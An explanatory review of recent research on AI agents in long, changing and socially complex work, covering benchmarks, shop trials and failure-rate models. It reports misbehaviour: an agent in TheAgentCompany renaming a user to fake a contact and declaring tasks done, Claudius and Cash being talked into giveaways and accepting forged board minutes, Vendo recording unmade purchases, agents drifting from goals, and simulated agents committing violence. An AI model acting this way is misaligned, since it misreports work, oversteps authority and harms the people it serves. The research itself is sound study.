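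Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on five models and reported how many points out of 100 each lost when instructions arrived gradually. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, the smallest loss among the new models and about 30% less than the 19.3 points lost by the much older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 points despite having the highest score with full instructions, so a model's rank on ordinary benchmarks is a poor guide to how well it copes with gradual instructions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same for questions that require combining several facts. One model started 5.1 points ahead of another and ended level with it, and letting models look up documents did not remove the loss.

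Li and colleagues also tested whether models are misled by their own earlier answers. They took finished conversations, replaced all of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. This raised the average score by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss, which suggests that the early guesses were not the whole problem.

The results behind that average varied widely by model and type of task. The change made DeepSeek V3.2 much worse, while the other four models recovered about 40% of their loss. It helped a lot on tasks that involve sending commands to other software but hurt performance on programming, perhaps because an early draft of a program contains useful work as well as mistakes. Premature answers therefore seem to explain a substantial part of the problem, but models also have some difficulty combining information from several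 messages.

### Programs whose specification keeps growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to a program when new requirements arrive. It has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight rounds, for a total of 196 rounds. In each round, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote in the previous round, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent has to decide how to organize the code and then work from that code in later rounds.

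In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches code files. The tool has to handle only Python in the first round. The second round adds two more languages, the third searching by code structure, the fourth automatic corrections, and the fifth another three languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the tool in round one has a lot to redo in round two.

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested passed every round of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8% of rounds. This standard is harsh because each round includes the tests from earlier rounds, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later round. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of rounds when only the tests for new features were counted.

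Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. They gave each function (a named section of a program) a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that sits in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one large function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten small ones that weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 50%. If an agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to 30 paths and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%. If it instead writes two more small functions, erosion falls to 45%. Programmers generally prefer the second version because they can change one small function without understanding the rest.

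Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful, rose in 75.5% of runs. Orlanski and colleagues compared the runs with the histories of 473 Python projects written mostly by people. Erosion rose in 53% of those projects, and the typical increase per step was about a fifth as large as the agents'. That ratio is rough, because a step in a project's history can be a much smaller or larger change than a round of the benchmark.

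These measures describe code that people find hard to change. It is less certain whether the agents also found it harder to change. The average cost of a round more than doubled from the first to the last, and the share of rounds in which agents passed even the core tests fell from 65% to 36%. But the later rounds may have asked for more difficult features, and a bigger program takes longer to read even if it is well written. To separate these causes, researchers could give agents well-organized code at the start of round four and see whether they do better than with their own.

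*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with requirements taken from the histories of seven open-source projects. The best model scored 38% when it had to build on its own earlier work, whereas models score over 80% on isolated tasks. The agents kept adding new features at a steady rate, but they broke old ones faster than they repaired them. Later work that depended on the broken parts also failed.

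*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could make all the changes between two releases of a program in one go. GPT-5.4 completed 12 of the 48 jobs. GPT-5.2 completed 11 (23%), compared with 73% of the single repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The jobs involve changes to 21 files on average, so their size alone could explain most of the drop. How the agents failed is more relevant to the clinic. Weaker models mostly had trouble with their tools or wrote invalid code, while stronger ones more often misread the release notes that served as their instructions.

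These benchmarks mostly add requirements rather than withdraw them. In *SlopCodeBench*, the old tests apply until the end. The clinic's consent rule, by contrast, outlaws some reminders the developer has already programmed. The Decoder reports that Laban expects larger drops in performance when users change their minds.

### Have newer models caught up?

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes models released up to autumn 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

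| Model and effort setting | Rounds with all tests passed | Rounds with all new tests passed | Rounds with core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9% | 17% | 58% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8% | 21% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14% | 30% | 74% | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 13% | 28% | 72% | 50% | 24% |
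| GPT-5.2 Codex, high | 10% | 22% | 56% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 15% | 28% | 67% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16% | 32% | 69% | 56% | 16% |
| Human projects | | | | 34% | 19% |

Verbosity has improved the most, and GPT-6 Astra's code is now slightly less verbose than the average human project. Erosion has improved less and depends heavily on effort. These results are averages over all rounds, so they don't show whether newer models' code deteriorates more slowly or just starts out better.

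Success rates have risen, but it is hard to say whether they have risen as fast as time horizons on clean tasks. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 at medium effort, the odds of passing a round's core tests (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) roughly doubled, as did the odds of passing all its new tests. In METR's formula, the odds equal (h/t)^β, where h is the time horizon and t is the task length. If the slope β is 1, doubling the odds corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. Opus 5.5 came out a little less than a year after Opus 4.5, long enough for about three doublings on clean tasks.

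That looks like a large growth gap, but its size depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.4, as Greenblatt's estimates imply for big programming projects, doubling the odds corresponds to two and a half doublings of the horizon, and the gap almost disappears. We don't know the slope for these problems, so we can't tell whether the gap is large or close to zero.

### Would a better brief solve the problem?

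One objection is that vagueness is the client's fault, because the agent could build what the clinic wanted if the clinic wrote it down.

The experiments support part of this. Models did almost as well with a list of all the pieces of an instruction as with the original, so a client who knows what she wants should say it all at once. If she forgets something, she should start a new conversation with a complete list, as Laban and colleagues recommend. A scaffold could do this for her by collecting the requirements as they arrive and giving the full list to a fresh copy of the model.

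But clients often don't know what they want. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people brief an AI for long projects. They asked 16 professionals at their own institution, mostly software engineers, researchers and designers with a lot of experience using AI tools, to choose a project that would take a few months. Each participant spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, in varying order, then explained the differences in an interview.

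The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175-word average for those written for a colleague. The colleague's brief typically gave a goal, some reasons to care about it and a few open questions, while the AI's listed required outputs, approved sources and points at which it had to stop and check in. Petridis et al. compare the first kind to a compass and the second to "railway tracks". One participant told the AI to wait for approval of its search criteria before starting a literature review. Another worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would work out that the project needed something simple.

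In the interviews, participants acknowledged that people often don't know clearly what they want when a project starts. They were writing rigid instructions even though they expected to discover the goal along the way. Many said they would prefer an AI that questioned the plan and helped them work out what they wanted, but they didn't trust current systems to handle vague instructions.

This is evidence about what people believe, since no AI carried out any of the projects. The participants formed their views using models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which are now well out of date, and people whose jobs involve writing technical specifications may be unusually inclined to write detailed ones. Still, 346 words is very little for several months of work. A participant with a whole day would have written more, but even with unlimited time, the clinic's manager could not have described a consent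 rule that nobody had announced yet. The *SlopCodeBench* website makes the same point as Brooks, that nobody can know the full specification of real software at the start.

*SlopCodeBench* gives agents a written specification and examples in each round, which is about as clear as client instructions get, yet the agents' code still deteriorated. Orlanski and colleagues then tried to improve the instructions, listing bad habits to avoid in one version and telling the agent to write a plan first in another. The list of bad habits reduced average erosion by between 34% and 58%, depending on the model, but in most cases the code still got worse at about the same rate from this better starting point. The agents also passed all the tests in slightly fewer of the rounds, and each round cost 12% more on average.

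A stronger version of the objection is that the deterioration may not matter much when agents can write a program as easily as they copied gotree. If the clinic's requirements change in week three, the agent could rewrite the program from scratch using the updated list, just as a user can start a new conversation. This might work well for the code, but the agent couldn't start over with text messages that patients have already received or bookings they have already made. The list would also have to include everything people had learned from the first version, such as what ZZ means.

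Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI could help clients find out what they want by producing a rough draft of the result, doing a small trial run of the whole project, and agreeing with the client on when to check in. They haven't built or tested any of these, but the first is much like the mock-up of a booking screen that the clinic's developer made on her first day. An agent could make ten such mock-ups in an afternoon, but the receptionists would have to find time to look at them and might not choose the one that the finance office likes.

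## Can agents work among people whose interests conflict?

A clear brief can still leave out what the people around a project want from it. Suppose a director asks an agent to find out whether the company's two support offices, in Leeds and Lyon, should use the same software. The director can commission the study, but only the head of IT can approve the purchase. The Leeds supervisor has no formal say, but the software will be useless if her staff keep using their spreadsheets, so the agent needs her consent as well. The director has also mentioned in confidence that one office may close, which the agent must not reveal when it asks the supervisor how many calls her team handles. Perhaps the director has already chosen Lyon and wants a report that supports the choice, in which case an even-handed comparison of software is not what the director wants.

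All of this is the political context of the work: who may decide, who must consent, what the agent may tell to whom, and which stated aim is not the real one. Projects have a political context even when everyone behaves well, as the three offices at the clinic did. The survey *Work Agents*, by Xu and colleagues, covers part of this context under "persistence". Some work stays open after the agent delivers its result because other people still have to assess, approve or add to it. The survey leaves the problem of coordinating responsibilities across an organization's roles for future research.

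Political context is hard to simulate. A test designer can invent a supervisor who fears for her job, but a language model trained to be helpful will usually play her. If the agent asks why her team is slow, the simulated supervisor will probably tell it, while a real one might blame the phones. A real supervisor would also remember the conversation. If she learned in June that the agent had already known about the closure in March, she might stop answering its questions and warn her friends in other departments.

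Scoring is no easier. A program can check whether the supervisor agreed to the new software, but an agent could win her agreement by lying and still get full marks. The harm from the lie would appear months later, on another project that nobody was testing.

### Colleagues and customers played by models

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company where an agent works with the usual office programs and can message its colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the colleagues, each of whom has a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The benchmark has 175 tasks, from programming to finance and personnel, and took about 3,000 hours of work to create. Each task awards points for intermediate steps, such as contacting the right finance director about an ambiguous question. The score for a task is

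score = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × (1 if the agent finished the task, otherwise 0)

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from spring 2025, finished 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it didn't finish, so it was not generally failing at the last step.

Most models did badly on tasks that required the chat program. In one task, an agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi from the frontend team, but the agent treated the task as complete without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask, so it changed a different user's name to that person's. Agents did better at programming than at administration and finance. Xu and colleagues suspect this is partly because model developers concentrate on programming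 and have much more public data for it.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) credits the simulated chat with "reflecting the social dynamics of real workplaces". That seems generous, because the simulated colleagues mostly hold information the agent needs and have little reason to withhold it. The tasks also have well-defined goals. Nobody timed or scored people on them, so it is unclear how many of the agents' failures a human newcomer would share. The 30% figure is also several model generations old. Later researchers have reused the setting, for example in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which keeps the simulated employees but gives agents many more tools.

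Customer service tests come closer to a conflict of interest. In tau-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, a model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent must follow the company's written rules. The customer may want a refund that the rules forbid. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. Sierra's follow-up benchmark, tau²-bench, added a phone company whose customers must do some of the steps themselves. When it appeared in June 2025, the best models completed about half of the phone company tasks. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 completed 97% of them.

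Agents improved very quickly at holding to a rule while a customer pressed them to break it, which is some of the clearest evidence against a growth gap for work that involves other people. But the agents had a written rule, the company's interest always came first, and the customer never came back. In the Leeds and Lyon study, the agent would first have to work out whose wishes should count.

Researchers have tested confidentiality and negotiation separately. In CRMArena-Pro, a 2025 benchmark from Salesforce, agents showed almost no awareness, unless prompted, that some customer and company information should stay confidential. Instructions to protect it helped, but often made the agents worse at their main task. In 2025, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had agents negotiate prices on behalf of buyers and sellers. Some models consistently got better deals than others, and some agents overspent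 or accepted unreasonable offers. Each negotiation was a one-time deal, so an agent that exploited the other side faced no later consequences.

### Project Vend: a shop that couldn't refuse its customers

Project Vend involved real people and lasted for months. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits", with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

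The customers were Anthropic's employees, who wanted cheap goods and enjoyed testing the agent. They talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and then into applying them to prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

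Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. But Claudius was also bad at running a shop, and some of its mistakes had nothing to do with pressure. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

### Adding a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius could now look up what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. A boss agent, Seymour Cash, was meant to set targets and stop the giveaways. A third agent, Clothius, designed and sold T-shirts and other company merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

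After Cash arrived as manager, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item. Cash denied over a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so a request that persuaded Claudius was likely to persuade Cash too.

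Procedures helped more. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, which led to higher prices, longer waits and more realistic promises. Clothius also worked well, partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.

The agents remained poor at judging who had authority. During a vote on a name for the new boss, Claudius believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg". After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir was now the company's actual CEO, and Anthropic's staff had to step in. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone, and offered $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage.

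Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. In the Journal's account, one reporter invented minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's powers, and both agents went along with it.

The cause of the improvement between the two phases is unclear because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the roles, and the customers changed too. Anthropic admits that results improved partly because employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. In most organizations, people who want something have better reasons to keep asking, as the clinic's finance office would if it needed billing codes.

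### From the office fridge to a shop and a café

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. One journalist tried to make a request look official with a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff, but Vendo refused it. Vendo did better than Claudius did with the invented board minutes, but the two tricks may not be comparable. Vendo also refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and even the first Claudius refused orders for sensitive items while it was giving away cubes. Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

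Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that people probably couldn't run a vending machine much better than the agents do. He said that agents do better with simpler operations, and that shops and cafés are messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

The shop is Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, hired the staff and wrote an attendance policy. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but lost track of its own policy and took no further action for months. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. According to Scottish Legal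 News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision before carrying it out.

Headlines portrayed Luna as a ruthless machine, but Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Luna's reason for changing its mind is less clear. It may have given in to the last person who pressed it, as Claudius often did. But part of the prompting was a reminder that the worker had already been warned, which is a good reason to do more than warn them again. An agent that forgets its past dealings with people can't treat them consistently, even if it judges each conversation well.

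The Stockholm café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Mona obtained permits for outdoor seating, arranged accounts with suppliers and hired baristas, and the café passed a Swedish labor inspection. The office shop never had real dealings with institutions like these. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 while Mona spent over $16,000, partly on supplies it didn't need. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November, most days still brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

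The losses are weak evidence about whether agents can handle people, because many new cafés and shops fail under human managers too, and Andon Labs has no similar human-run shop for comparison.

### How close is this to a real organization?

| Setting | Whom the agent deals with | What they want | Do they remember? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Models playing employees | Little that conflicts with the task | No, the company resets |
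| tau-bench | A model playing a customer | Sometimes a thing the rules forbid | No, each conversation stands alone |
| Project Vend | Office staff | Bargains and amusement | Yes, but little depends on it |
| Andon Market | Employees and the public | Steady work, useful goods | Yes, for months |

Andon Market is the closest example, because its staff have to work with Luna again the next day. Even there, Andon Labs limits the consequences by formally employing the workers, guaranteeing their pay and reviewing serious decisions. These safeguards are responsible, but they mean that a worker who disagrees with Luna can turn to someone else. Luna also has no colleagues of equal rank who could block its plans.

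No published study has given an agent a project in which several departments want incompatible things, had it work with real people for weeks, and compared it with a human manager. Nor has anyone repeated such a project with successive models to see how fast they improve. Customer-service scores rose very fast once the rules were in writing. Project Vend improved too, but too many things changed at once to calculate a rate of improvement. There is no trend to measure for how well agents handle hidden aims and informal vetoes.

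### Reasons to expect less trouble

Models may already have much of the necessary skill. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, and the models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate people online. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where one was more persuasive than the other. Such an agent might well guess that the Leeds supervisor is worried about her job and find a tactful way to ask about call numbers.

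These results make it less likely that agents fail because they can't read people. But the tests measure whether a model can interpret a described situation, not whether it acts on that interpretation. The agent in TheAgentCompany received a plain suggestion to meet Chen Xinyi and didn't act on it. Claudius, too, could explain why its discount made no sense. Persuasiveness helps only an agent that knows what it should persuade people to do, and an agent that talks the supervisor into a bad plan may find her less cooperative next time.

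The other argument is that organizations will change so that agents need less political skill. The changes that helped Claudius most were of this kind. For example, requiring customers to pay before the shop orders prevents a whole class of arguments. Companies already do this for people, with approval limits and written job descriptions. Wikipedia did it for ClueBot, a program that looked for vandalism and could overrule human editors. Editors objected during the debates over its approval, and the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, according to research described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026).

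If many organizations follow, agents could become useful in them well before they understand office politics, and the gap would close as fast as organizations reorganize. However, people on Wikipedia argued publicly for weeks before they agreed on what the bot could do, and that argument was itself political work. New rules also cover only the conflicts that people are willing to discuss. The company could publish a list of who approves which purchases, but a director who has privately chosen Lyon has little reason to put that in writing.

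## Can agents hold to one purpose over weeks?

Luna ran the shop every day but went months without enforcing its attendance policy. It had lost track of something it set out to do; the problem wasn't that people wanted different things. An agent on a six-week project has many chances to make the same mistake. In week five, the clinic's developer still has to remember that the nurse must not be double-booked, even if the developer has spent the past four days on text reminders.

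A time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can keep running. In 2025, Anthropic claimed 30 hours of continuous software work for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which doesn't contradict the model's 50% time horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes. In a LessWrong thread started by the user tdko, one commenter pointed out that anybody can make an old model work for 30 hours by slowing it down.

Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan. The picture has to evolve because a plan that ignored the clinic's new consent rule would be consistent but wrong. Coherence also requires more than a large context window, since an agent that can process a whole book at once may still start work on Monday with no memory of what it did on Friday.

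An agent can also keep its aim without making progress. One example is the agent in TheAgentCompany that renamed a user account instead of finding the colleague it needed. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), it then sent the wrong person a question addressed to the missing colleague, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

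### The half-life model

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In this model, an agent has the same small chance of failing during every minute of a task, counted in human time, and one failure ruins the task. Let S(t) be its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes. To complete a task of length *a* + *b*, it has to get through the first part and then the second, so

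S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

Only an exponential curve has this property at every length. The chance is one half when *t* equals the 50% horizon, T50, which fixes the curve:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so T50 is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes only a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to survive both days. The horizon for any other success rate *p* comes from setting S(t) equal to *p* and solving for *t*:

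t = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would complete tasks of a given length 99% of the time about 22 months after they first completed them half the time.

GPT-5's results from August 2025 don't fit the half-life model well. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes under the half-life model, but the measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes. According to the thread started by tdko, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes the predicted value, so GPT-5's results alone can't refute the half-life model. The figures also depend on the choice of tasks, since METR later put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes on its larger task suite.

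Other models deviate in the same direction. The 80% horizons in METR's 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a curve with one more number, *k*:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

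This is the half-life model if *k* is 1, but if *k* is lower, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. *k* was below 1 for every AI model, usually near 0.6, and hardly changed as they improved. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 corresponds to a *k* of about 0.67. With that *k*, GPT-5 would succeed 17% of the time on a task four times as long as its horizon, while the half-life model predicts 6%.

For people, *k* was about 0.37. METR's human testers completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would give 6%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but noted that mixing testers of different ability could produce the same pattern.

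The choice of curve matters most for work that must be reliable. The curve with *k* puts the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99 times out of 100, at about one-twentieth of what METR's curve predicts. The two curves fit the data about equally well, so nobody knows, even roughly, what the 99% horizon is for today's agents.

### Bad luck or missing skill?

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure seem to fall over time when it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard half of its tasks and 16 hours on the easy half. Its average success rate is 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, average success would drop from 45% to 20%. The decline is smaller in the mixture because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at four hours, so doubling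 their length adds few failures.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's was, METR's curve could look exactly the same whether the risk of failure within each task is falling, constant or rising. Testing the agent on more tasks of the same kind wouldn't resolve this ambiguity.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If one half-life of 137 minutes applied to all the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, each attempt would have a 40% to 63% chance of success. Six attempts would then all succeed or all fail on fewer than 7% of the tasks. In METR's results for GPT-5, this happened on about two-thirds of them, so success depended mostly on the task rather than luck.

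Chance still partly determines whether an agent completes a task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that estimated the task length at which four attempts have a 50% chance of all succeeding. The ordinary 50% horizon was, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. It would be four times as long if agents had a constant failure rate, and the same length if an agent always passed or always failed any given task.

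Trying again helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. On a programming benchmark, a test can show this, but a clinic with six versions of an appointment system would have to install each one and see which gave the receptionists the fewest problems.

### What repairing mistakes is worth

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and has a 1% chance of making a serious error at each one. If it never repairs an error, its chance of success is 0.99^200, or 13%. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance of an unrepaired error falls to 0.1% per step, and its chance of success rises to 0.999^200, or 82%.

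This encouraging calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to repair, but misunderstandings are usually harder. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the agent misunderstands on the first day what the clinic wants, and never finds out. Its chance of success falls from 82% to 57%. Halving the project's length would raise that only to 63%, because a shorter project is just as easy to misunderstand. An agent can get much better at fixing slips, and therefore at long programming tasks, without improving as much at projects like this.

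### Which explanation do the experiments support?

At least five things could make agents fail on long tasks. Each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | What should help if it is right |
|---|---|
| Chance errors: every step carries a small risk | Trying the task again |
| Missing skills: some part is beyond the agent | Teaching it that part |
| Limited context window: the model can't hold all the text, or works worse with more of it | The same work with less text |
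| Poor memory: the agent loses what it learned, or remembers it wrongly | An accurate record of earlier work |
| Goal drift: the agent gradually departs from its assigned aim | Restating the aim |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made each step trivial so that missing skills couldn't explain failures. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each. Every turn, they named one word and the model had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without reasoning first, made almost no mistakes on the first turn but was more likely than not to have made one within 15 turns.

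Accuracy on single steps also fell as the conversation went on, so the failure rate wasn't constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further when they inserted errors into the history. The models, including larger ones, seemed to continue the pattern of mistakes.

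Models that reason before answering weren't affected by their earlier errors. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. Newer models had therefore largely overcome one cause of failure on simple addition by 2025. That progress may not extend to real projects, because reasoning models still stuck to their early guesses in the experiments that revealed instructions one piece at a time.

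Zhao tested the half-life model's assumption that agents do the first part of a long task as well as they would do it on its own. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of arithmetic, multiplying each result by one listed number and adding another. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 attempts at the long one.

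Three more experiments, one with a different model, gave similar results. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in performance came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, and little came from carrying out more steps. This supports the explanation based on context, at least for small models. If it holds in the clinic project, an agent might handle the text reminders worse just because its instructions also covered billing, the waiting list and the login.

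Goal drift is harder to isolate. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to situations that favored a competing goal. All the models drifted to some degree, though the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its assigned goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Drift correlated with the agents' growing tendency to copy patterns from the context as it got longer. If that tendency causes the drift, goal drift and the repetition of earlier errors may be two forms of the same problem, and both might shrink as models get better at using long texts.

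These experiments are consistent with all five explanations, and how much each one matters probably depends on the kind of work. Execution errors matter most in long, repetitive tasks where every step is easy. Missing skills seem to matter a great deal in METR's suite. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could keep to one purpose for weeks while the right way to pursue it changed.

### Running a business for a simulated year

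Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in February 2025, was an early attempt to measure coherence over very long runs. An agent operates a simulated vending machine, orders stock from suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. Agents rarely recovered from these failures, and some threatened legal action.

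Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, which is evidence against a full context window as the cause. The agents seem to have first gone wrong over something small, such as a delivery they believed was late, and then treated each new event as part of the same crisis.

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and starts the agent with $500. Claude Opus 4.5 ended with about $5,000 in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make roughly $63,000. Profits can't be converted into time horizons, so we can't tell from this improvement whether coherence is growing as fast as skill at clean tasks.

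A newer test, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), penalizes forgetting more directly. An agent runs a simulated startup for a year with $200,000, choosing contracts, assigning employees and paying salaries. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients who offer good money and then secretly increase the work until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own failures, but it sees just the last 20 turns of its history and any notes it has written in a notepad.

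The simulation also rewards persistence. Repeated work for one client makes that client's later jobs up to 50% smaller, but slightly weakens the company's relationship with its other clients. An agent that picks a few honest clients and stays with them does much better than one that takes whichever job looks best each day.

Of the 12 models tested, only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 finished with more than $1 million on average. Opus 4.6 came first with $1.27 million, and GLM-5 finished with almost as much for one-eleventh of the computing cost. Seven models lost money. Half of the models accepted dishonest clients' contracts more often than if they had chosen at random. The agent's notes contained a list of clients to work with in only 6 of 30 runs.

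Use of the notepad was the strongest predictor of success, but this doesn't show that better notes would help the weaker models succeed, because a model that keeps good notes may also choose better contracts. A fairer test would give a weak model the notes of a strong one. The agent's purpose in this simulation also never changes. It has to make money and can check its balance at any time, while the clinic's developer has no such number to check.

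### Open-ended runs

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Every town had the same roles, resources and rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson, and only the underlying models differed. Agents could propose laws and vote on them, and they died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | What happened |
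|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes, 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes accumulated steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; everyone was dead within four days |
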